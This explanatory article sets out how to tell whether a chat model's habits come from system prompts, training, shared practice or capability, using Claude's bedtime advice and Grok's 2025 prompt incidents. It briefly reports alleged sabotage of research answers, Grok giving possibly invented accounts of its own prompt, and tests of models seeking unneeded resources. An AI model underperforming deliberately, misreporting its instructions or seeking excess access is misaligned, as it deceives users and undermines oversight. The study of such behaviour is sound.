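# How to tell whether a language model's behaviour comes from its own training or system prompt, or from abilities that capable chat models share

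## The competing explanations and what each predicts

People who talk to a chat model for long notice habits, such as a pet phrase, an outburst of apparent despair over a coding task, or a drift into spiritual talk when two copies converse. A habit may come from instructions that the company running the model placed before the conversation, from the data and rewards used to train that one model, from training methods that most developers share, or from abilities that any sufficiently capable model has. The source affects how easily the habit can be changed, since the company can edit an instruction in minutes, while a trained habit usually stays until the next model. It also affects how widely a finding applies, because a quirk of one product reveals very little about language models in general.

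In May 2026 the press reported that Claude, Anthropic's chat model, kept telling people to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of complaints on Reddit going back months. Claude had told one user to sleep three times in a night, and often told another to do so at about 8:30 in the morning. Users guessed that this was a wellbeing feature or a ploy to save computing power. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought the model was repeating phrases from the many books about human sleep in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested hidden instructions, or a conversation close to the limit on how much text the model can take in. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) added another possible cause, a line about user wellbeing in the "constitution" that sets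 out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models.

McAllister's remark suggests that the behaviour comes from training, since fixing a faulty instruction would not require a future model. It doesn't establish what in training caused the behaviour, or whether other companies' models do the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports many theories but no test of them.

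### How developers make a chat model

Developers start with pre-training, in which they show a network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a worked multiplication, the network has to multiply, and to continue a story, it has to keep track of what the characters want. A base model can already serve as a rough assistant if someone lays out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model continue the assistant's part. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the dialogue to set the tone.

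Post-training then turns the base model into a dependable assistant. Three methods do most of the work:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable.

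A developer's preferences shape the model through the scores. For sensitive conversations, Anthropic describes rewarding answers based on feedback from real people and on data it generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. A company with different raters and a different ideal would reward different answers.

### What surrounds the model in use

In most products, the trained model receives more than the user's message. The operator puts a system prompt before it, containing instructions that the user often cannot see. A chat template adds special markers to show which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. Many products also add notes from earlier chats, stated preferences or search results. The model receives all of this as one long text, called its context.

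Two people can therefore question the same model and get answers to different inputs. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps begins with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send text to the model directly. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Opus 4 which model it was through the API, without the app's prompt, and got a noticeably vaguer answer than the details in that prompt would support.

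The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes lower-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Because of this randomness, the same question can get many different answers, and a model's "habit" is the rate at which a behaviour appears across them.

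A long conversation is itself in Claude's context, and the app can add more information. This weakens Quiroz-Gutierrez's reason for judging the wellbeing theory of the sleep puzzle unlikely, which was that Claude gets no information about a person's usage. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) includes a prompt dated 18 January, months before the press reports, that tells Claude to care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing" throughout the conversation. The prompt also mentions a long-conversation reminder that Anthropic may append to the user's message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has much the same passages in its version of 9 November. Neither prompt mentions sleep, so they show only that a deployment cause is possible.

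### Four explanations

**Deployment context.** On this account, the behaviour comes from text or settings around the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three product changes: a new default for how much reasoning the model does, a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning, and a prompt edit meant to shorten answers. The API was unaffected. Only one of the three changes involved the prompt's wording, so checking the prompt alone is not enough. xAI likewise blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" when its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

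Prompt leakage occurs when instructions show up in a model's behaviour and an observer credits the behaviour to the model itself. Users can mislead themselves this way. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern describes someone who complained that the Claude 4 models could not manage the simplest copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt written for ChatGPT.

**Model-specific training** attributes a behaviour to one model's own data or rewards. Jadhav's *Claudialect* (2026) distinguishes two sources of wording in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person wrote the whimsical verbs that the interface displays while it works, and a setting changes them, but the model's own phrases come from training. In one example, Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. Jadhav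 holds that only a new model changes these phrases, which is slightly overstated, since a prompt can mask a phrase without removing the tendency behind it. Rewards can also affect behaviour they were not meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality.

Under the **shared practice** explanation, models behave alike because developers train on much the same public writing, use the same families of methods and often want the same manner. In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. These were a product feature, so they are not evidence of what the underlying model had learned, but they do show OpenAI pursuing the aim that people suspected was behind Claude's bedtime advice. If both companies also reward concern for the user's rest during training, both models may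 start to nag, even if they share no private dataset and neither has become much more capable.

Models can also share a behaviour because they learned from similar text. Marks and colleagues note that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such language. They attribute it to the network modelling the assistant on the people in its training text, who would show emotion in that position.

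**Capability or architecture.** The behaviour may instead depend on the model's general ability, or on how the network reads and writes text. Several chat models wrongly insist that a seahorse emoji exists, then produce muddled output when they try to print it. Spicker attributes the muddled output to a gap between what a model has learned about the world and what it has learned about its own output vocabulary. The false belief could have another origin. Theia Vogel, in an analysis that Duncan quotes, observes that GPT-5, Claude and others share it, perhaps because many people in the training text hold it or because an emoji set with so many sea animals makes it a natural guess. So the belief may come from shared practice, and the muddled output from architecture.

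### Why "artifact or capacity" is too few choices

Artifact evidence ties a behaviour to one model's own training data, rewards, learned representations or system prompt. Capacity-dependence means the behaviour's rate depends on general capability or architecture, so comparable models show it too. These are working labels, and they make it easy to take the shortcut of testing a rival's model and attributing the behaviour to capacity if it appears there.

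In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. One company's private data cannot easily explain a habit that three companies' models share. A lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because the same pool of answers also compared time to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), so the models could produce other metaphors. The remaining explanation is that the river is a stock image in human writing, and that post-training does little to reduce the models' use of it, or even increases it.

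Most habits probably have a part that models share and a part specific to each model. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.857, and answers from different models had a similarity of 0.750. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about 8 different models on average. That number would be near 1 if each model's answers were unlike any other model's, and about 22 by chance if the models were interchangeable.

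The table gives what each explanation leads one to expect, other things being equal.

| Explanation | Remove the prompt and other added text | Change the developer | Raise capability | Test the base model | Remove the suspected data or reward and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Behaviour stops or drops sharply | Behaviour follows the text or setting, whichever model gets it | No fixed trend, though abler models may follow the text more closely | Absent without the added text | Little change |
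| Model-specific training | Behaviour persists | Absent or much rarer | No steady trend across developers; jumps between versions | Absent if post-training is the source, present if pre-training data is | Behaviour drops |
| Shared practice | Behaviour persists | Present wherever training is similar | Little trend once training is held fixed | Present if common text is the source, rare if common post-training is | One developer's special data matters little; dropping the common practice matters a lot |
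| Capability or architecture | Behaviour persists | Present in models of similar ability or design | Rate moves with ability, up for skills and down for errors | Present in some form if the model is able enough and the format allows it | Little change unless general ability falls |

Removing the prompt is the easiest test and a good way to detect a deployment cause, but it cannot separate the other three explanations, which have the same entry in the first column. The base-model column is also hard to interpret, because a base model can be capable of a behaviour but seldom show it if it has not been trained or prompted to write as an assistant.

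### When causes combine

More than one row can apply to the same behaviour. A cause is necessary if the behaviour does not occur without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own. Removing a suspected cause tests whether it is necessary, and adding it somewhere new tests whether it is sufficient. If Claude stopped telling people to go to bed once the wellbeing passage was removed, the passage would be necessary in that setting. Pasting the passage into a rival model's prompt would test whether it is sufficient.

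A habit often depends on general ability, but ability alone is seldom enough to produce it. A model that can't keep track of a conversation after three messages can't remark on how long the user has been chatting, but a model that can follow a six-hour session may still never mention bedtime because it was trained to be brisker. Suppose, with invented figures, that a habit appears in 30% of long chats when a model is both capable and trained to be warm, and in none when either is missing. Removing either cause would eliminate the habit, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 30% is due to capability.

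Two causes can also independently produce the same behaviour. Anthropic puts guidance on wellbeing into both Claude's prompt and its training. If either were enough to produce the bedtime advice, the advice would continue after the prompt was deleted, and an investigator would wrongly rule out the prompt as a cause.

A model's size and its developer can both affect the same measurement. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, scores models by the share of interactions in which they do not produce confidently negative experiences. Fortune (2026) reports that larger models scored as less "happy" than smaller ones in every model family tested, a family being the related models of one developer. That looks like capacity-dependence. But the scores also varied widely between models, which looks like an effect of training. Grok 4.2 was the happiest of the frontier models and Gemini 3.1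 Pro the least happy. Training may also explain part of the difference between large and small models, because a developer may train the smaller model differently.

Suppression is training that hides an ability or tendency, so a model that doesn't show one may still have it. Marks and colleagues observe that AI assistants often express emotions unless developers specifically train them not to. If one company trains this out and a second does not, only the second company's model will seem emotional, and comparing the two will make a common tendency look specific to that model.

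A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it is to judge the cause from outside. The developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research and routed the work to competitors' models instead. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company does not degrade such answers "at serving time" but had limited some AI research skills when training its model Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). He denied one deployment cause and acknowledged a training cause, but his reply does not settle whether the skills are gone or merely hidden, and a user cannot tell from a poor answer. Anyone who judged the model's general ability by those answers would underestimate it.

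### How much a finding should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a piece of evidence. In its odds form, for explanations *A* and *B* and a finding *E*:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, how strongly one should favour *A* over *B* after seeing the finding. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if *A* is true divided by its probability if *B* is true. If both explanations make the finding equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking or repeatable the finding is.

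Suppose Claude still gives the bedtime advice over the API with no system prompt. Say, for illustration, that this result had a 90% chance if the cause is Claude's own training, 90% if it is a habit common to all capable chat models, and 10% if it is the app's prompt. The result is then nine times as likely under training as under the prompt, so even odds between those two become 9 to 1 in favour of training. The result doesn't help distinguish Claude's own training from the shared habit, because it is equally likely under both.

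Measured convergence depends on the baseline, which is often overlooked. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity close to zero, so almost any resemblance looked like convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed it roughly two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

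Ratios from several findings can be multiplied only if the findings are independent, given the explanation. Hundreds of Reddit posts about bedtime do not provide hundreds of separate ratios, because the posters were using the same company's models, many of them probably through the same app and prompt. All four explanations also predict these posts.

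## Measuring the effect so that models can be compared

The Reddit posts about Claude's bedtime advice record the times people noticed it and leave out every late-night chat in which Claude never mentioned sleep. To compare Claude with another company's model, an investigator needs to measure how often each model gives such advice across whole conversations, using the same method for both.

### Defining and scoring the behaviour

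Before reading the conversations, the investigator writes a definition of the behaviour. For the sleep habit, it might be "the model, unasked, urges the user to sleep, rest or stop for the night". The investigator also needs to decide how to count borderline cases, such as when a user mentions being exhausted or a model only wishes the user good night. Otherwise, someone who expects Claude to nag can count a "good night" from Claude and overlook the same words from a rival model.

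In 2025 newspapers described chatbots that had encouraged their users' delusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots do this. They wrote fourteen opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and over the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Their rubric listed four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusional premise as true, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help. Graders marked each instance in every reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5.

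Even with a written rubric, the two human graders often disagreed. Their scores for the eight behaviours had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main results were the same whichever grader's scores the team used, so a threefold difference is probably reliable despite this much disagreement, but a difference of a few percent might not be.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sorts replies into a few fixed categories. Some of the questions offer a model more resources or access than its task needs. The model can seek them, decline them or hedge, and only declining counts as "aligned". Deciding beforehand how to classify hedges stops an investigator from reclassifying them later to suit the result. Where hedges are placed still matters, because a cut-off on a scale can make a gradual difference between models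 look like a jump. The scorer also had to put replies in which the model misunderstood the question into one of the categories, which a "cannot tell" category would have avoided.

### Control conversations

Useful controls for the sleep habit would be equally long chats in which the user mentions that it is midday, and short chats late at night. If Claude recommends rest equally often in all of them, the late hour does not trigger the advice.

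Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, used a placebo in the same way. Models played a donation game, in which a player can give up one credit so that a partner receives three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in none of 24 decisions when the prompt included a report that its current partner had kept a credit in an earlier round. It gave in all 24 when the same report was about another player (the placebo), and in all 24 when there was no report. The model was therefore responding to the partner's record, since the report's negative tone alone would have reduced giving under the placebo too.

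Other controls test the measurement itself. In Kaplan's null test, each model answers every question twice, and the analysis compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so the true difference is zero. On the questions about resources, 2 of 40 such comparisons were statistically significant, as expected with a 5% error rate. Null tests matter especially when models report on their own inner states, where false positives are common. A positive control checks that the method can detect a real change. Without one, a finding of "no effect" may only mean that the method is too weak. For this check, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice, and its share of aligned answers was 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on correct advice.

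Investigators also need to test the models with comparable settings. Kaplan trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. When it reasoned step by step, it was only 1.2 points less aligned than the version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An investigator who tested Claude with reasoning on and a rival with it off could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models.

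### Choosing a judge

Few teams can read thousands of transcripts, so most have another language model score them. To check this judge, people should label a sample of transcripts without seeing its labels, and the sample should include plenty of examples of the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 2% of replies, a judge that labels every reply "absent" will agree with people 98% of the time.

Kaplan's scorer agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. But Kaplan labelled only 20 of the 60 sampled replies, and the reviewer who labelled all 60 was an AI assistant, so the check compares the scorer with another AI judge more than with people.

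A judge may also treat models from its own family differently. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family chose between answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no model judged its own writing. The analysis describes the average support *P*(*j*, *c*) that judge family *j* gives to answers from family *c* as

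$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ⱼ is the judge's general leaning, *b*꜀ is the strength of family *c*'s answers, and *γ* is any extra support this judge gives this family.

Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, which removes *b*꜀. Qwen's answers received support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other judges, while Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 percentage points from their own judge, and across the four families the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the same judge's support for its own family's answers and for other families' answers gives Qwen a bias of 0.160 and Yi almost none (−0.004). That difference includes *b*꜀, so a family that writes good answers will look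 biased.

Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. On average, judges assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned a token of other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes the effect.

The evidence from other judges is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable increase in score for a judge's own model. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. An investigator therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check the particular judge for this bias.

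Most of these studies compare the quality of answers, but studying a habit requires checking whether it is present. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comes closer because its judges decided whether each reply was unacceptable. Its analysis of 7,489 decisions found that judges were somewhat less likely to call a reply from their own model family unacceptable, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's replies were.

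Such leniency could make two models look different when they behave the same. Suppose Claude and a rival model both urge sleep in 20% of long chats, and a Claude judge catches all of the rival's cases but only three-quarters of Claude's. The measured rates would be 15% for Claude and 20% for the rival, so the habit would look more typical of the rival.

Hiding the models' names does not stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers slightly less when they could see who had written each one. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the preference. It is safer to use a judge from a model family that is not under test, and to have a judge from another family rescore at least part of the sample.

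Kaplan says the main scorer, Llama-3.3-70B, comes from a different family than either tested model, but one of those models was Llama 3.1 8B, from the same developer. This does little harm in Kaplan's study because it only compares versions of the same model, so a constant bias in the scorer cancels out. Such a bias could still distort a comparison of Llama with Qwen.

### How many conversations are enough

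Suppose an investigator tries a rival model in five long chats and it never mentions sleep. If its true rate is *p* and the chats are independent, the probability of seeing no instance in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Conversations, none showing the behaviour | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
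|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a habit is absent from five conversations, it could still appear in almost half of the model's conversations. For larger samples in which the habit never appears, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the 95% upper bound on its rate.

The same arithmetic gives the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule. Suppose Claude shows the habit in 30% of long chats, and we want to know whether the rival shows it equally often or never. A model with a 30% rate would show no instance in five long chats 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so five chats without the habit favour "never" by only about 6 to 1. Thirty such chats would favour it by more than 40,000 to 1.

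When both models show the behaviour, the uncertainty in both rates matters. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With measured rates of 30% and 10% in 30 chats each, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, and the 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost 40 points. Kaplan takes 2.8 standard errors, here 28 points, as the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time. Detecting a 14-point change that reliably would take four times as many chats. In Kaplan's data, the models' randomness caused much more of the noise than the scorer did, so extra questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have.

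All of this assumes independent samples, but turns within one conversation are not independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. Once it has told a user to go to bed, the topic is in the context, and the user may well have responded to it. A conversation with ten reminders may therefore contain only one event that needs explaining, with the first reminder leading to the other nine.

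A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If *k* conversations have *m* turns each, and the correlation between turns in the same conversation is *ρ*, the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Kirgis and colleagues had 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and interface, or 280 turns. If *ρ* were 0.5, a made-up value for illustration, those turns would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The team avoided treating turns as independent by calculating its confidence intervals from the variation between conversations.

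Repeating a single prompt 500 times gives a precise rate for that prompt but little information about the model's behaviour on others. Rewordings of the same question are not fully independent samples either. Kaplan had another model write six versions of each question and treated the six as one unit in the statistics.

### When the model changes under the same name

Even a careful measurement can go out of date quickly. When Wu and Xiao's prompts contained no information about the partner, the rate of giving rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name in the requests had not changed. In the controlled contrasts, a bad report about the current partner still reduced giving, and the same report about someone else still made no detectable difference.

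The cause is uncertain. Wu and Xiao's "primary engine" was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 from the next day, and in the earliest runs they did not log which model had answered. The provider may have altered a model, or a general model name may have started to point to a newer one. Not every contrast held across versions. A strong response to reports worded as percentages appeared in one version but not in another.

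Other studies have found similar changes. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Even a dated name, which is meant to fix the version, may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured a large effect with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May 2026, but in June the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The study concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a fault in the measuring software could also produce eight exact zeros.

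Chat apps can change just as quietly. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October, and found three changes:

- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days, and on those days its comments were about 16% longer.
- Mistral's average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 after an update that users saw mainly as a renamed option.
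- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days and then returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its description of its own knowledge cutoff stayed the same throughout.

Vasilyev found these shifts afterwards, by comparing daily averages across the month and by asking the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff.

Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. The method requests a single token and checks whether the probabilities have changed, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year per model. The study had no independent record of actual changes, so 37 is an estimate.

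Investigators should report every rate with the exact model version and the date. If the provider returns a more specific identifier than the name in the request, they should save that too. They should run the compared models on the same days and repeat a few fixed control questions throughout, so that they can spot sudden changes. It also helps to report each model's difference from its own control, such as the rate of bedtime advice in late chats minus the rate at midday. In Wu and Xiao's study, such differences generally lasted better than raw rates.

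### The winter-break claim

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some guessed that it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch tried to test this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task over the API with two system prompts, one that set the month as May and one that set it as December. Willison (2023) reports 477 answers for each month, with a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. The December answers were about 5% shorter, and the *p*-value was below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

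Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. It also quoted Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Databricks, who thought such a small difference could be due to chance.

Random variation between answers is unlikely to explain a *p*-value that small. But the 477 answers were repeated samples from only two prompts on one task, so the difference in length may be specific to those prompts and that task. To test whether December prompts in general give shorter answers than May prompts, Lynch would have needed many dates from each month, several tasks, and a control comparison between pairs of dates within the same month.

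Later work suggests that such a control would have found differences too. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the prompts of six open models. They always took the highest-scoring token, which removes the usual randomness. Between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These figures count changes in both directions, so they are not directly comparable with Lynch's 5%, but they show that changing the date can alter length even when neither date is a holiday.

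In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a seasonal pattern, testing nine models with every date of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 points between a model's best and worst dates, but the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was only 0.02. Two models' scores were both above or both below their yearly averages on only 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. If models had learned to put in less effort in December, their scores should have fallen together. The results make a seasonal habit shared by language models much less likely, though the study does not repeat Lynch's experiment, because it measured accuracy rather than length and did not include GPT-4 Turbo.

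The date in the prompt still complicates comparisons between models. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of test answers between right and wrong, though total scores moved by only about 2 points. None of the eleven widely used sets of evaluation software they examined fixed the date by default. An investigator who tests Claude on Monday and another model on Thursday may therefore unknowingly send them different prompts.

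## Ruling out the system prompt and other hidden text

The date is a small part of the text that users never see. If Claude's bedtime advice comes from that text, an investigator who goes straight to other companies' models or to training data could waste months. Checking the hidden text is much quicker, so it should come first. There are five steps:

1. Get the exact text that the product sends to the model.
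2. Run the model through the API with an empty system prompt.
3. Delete the product's prompt line by line.
4. Give the product's prompt to another model.
5. Give the suspect model a neutral prompt.

### Getting the exact text

With an open model, the investigator runs the software and can save everything the model receives. That includes the date, the descriptions of any tools, and the default system prompt that some chat templates insert when the programmer doesn't supply one. A company's app is harder to check. Willison points out that even the prompts Anthropic publishes omit the tool descriptions, which he got by asking Claude for an exact copy.

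A model asked about its system prompt may invent an answer. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, it claimed that its prompt told it to accept that narrative as real and to mention it even in reply to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this. xAI later confirmed that someone had changed the prompt to direct Grok towards a specific answer on a political topic, which fits Grok's account but doesn't confirm the wording Grok gave.

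Hidden instructions can make a model seem to have an odd character. In a 2026 experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro was prompted to be a warm helper for young children. The user, played by another model, was plainly an adult and described a disagreement with a spouse over investments. DeepSeek noted the adult subject matter in its written reasoning but still explained the finances as if to a child. A real user who could not see the prompt would probably have found this condescending. In another conversation, where the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, DeepSeek decided that it could drop its assigned role. Because models follow their prompts more closely in some conversations than in others, an investigator should test a prompt on the kind of conversation in which the behaviour appeared.

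People can also lose track of the prompts in their own experiments. In early 2026, an experimenter posted transcripts of self-play, where two copies of the same model talk to each other. The stated system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." A reader noticed that the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were both AIs, although that prompt doesn't mention it. The code contained another prompt that the experimenter had supposedly switched off, and the reader asked whether these conversations had used it. The experimenter answered the reader's other points but not this one.

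A model that learns it is talking to another AI may well start discussing what AIs are, and an observer could then mistake an effect of the prompt for Claude's own interest. When the experimenter later continued one of the conversations, Opus 4.5 mentioned a setup that described two AI instances. This supports the reader's suspicion, though the model may have made the setup up. Saving the complete request with each transcript would have shown whether the prompt contained such a description.

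### Running the model without the prompt

If the behaviour stops when the investigator uses the API with an empty system prompt, it depended on something in the app. The cause may not be the app's system prompt, since other product changes also contributed to the complaints about Claude Code. To check, the investigator copies the app's prompt into the API request. If the behaviour returns, the prompt is enough to produce it in that model. If it doesn't, the cause is probably elsewhere in the app.

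If the behaviour continues with an empty system prompt, the prompt is not necessary for it, but may still make it more common. Suppose Claude gives bedtime advice in 10% of long chats with an empty prompt and in 40% with the app's prompt. Checking only whether the advice ever appears without the app's prompt would miss this fourfold increase.

### The Grok incident of May 2025

xAI traced the "white genocide" replies to a change that someone made to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users had asked Grok about a baseball player's statistics and a picture of a dog, and received answers about South Africa. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process and that the company had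 reversed it.

Grok seemed to behave normally the next day. On 21 May it was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa and the Holocaust, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts.

xAI did not disclose the details of the edit, so the evidence is mostly the timing. The replies began around the time of the edit and stopped around the time of its reversal. A trained habit would be unlikely to appear and disappear within two days, unless xAI had replaced the model twice. One episode remains unexplained. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, but xAI had not confirmed this by 19 May.

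An earlier case was less clear. In February xAI acknowledged a prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation. After xAI removed the added lines, Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before, so the prompt was probably not the only cause. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also influencing Grok in other ways, such as further training. Different search results could also have changed the answers.

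### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a line xAI had added to the system prompt over the weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line the same day. Others suspected hateful posts in the training data, but Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that this would not explain such a sudden change after a single update.

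xAI gave a different cause in its statement of 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI had updated code that prepares the text for Grok. The update accidentally added eleven old instructions. To find which ones mattered, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in which xAI names three lines as responsible:

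- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its usual values and to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread. The users' posts were therefore part of the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Musk similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

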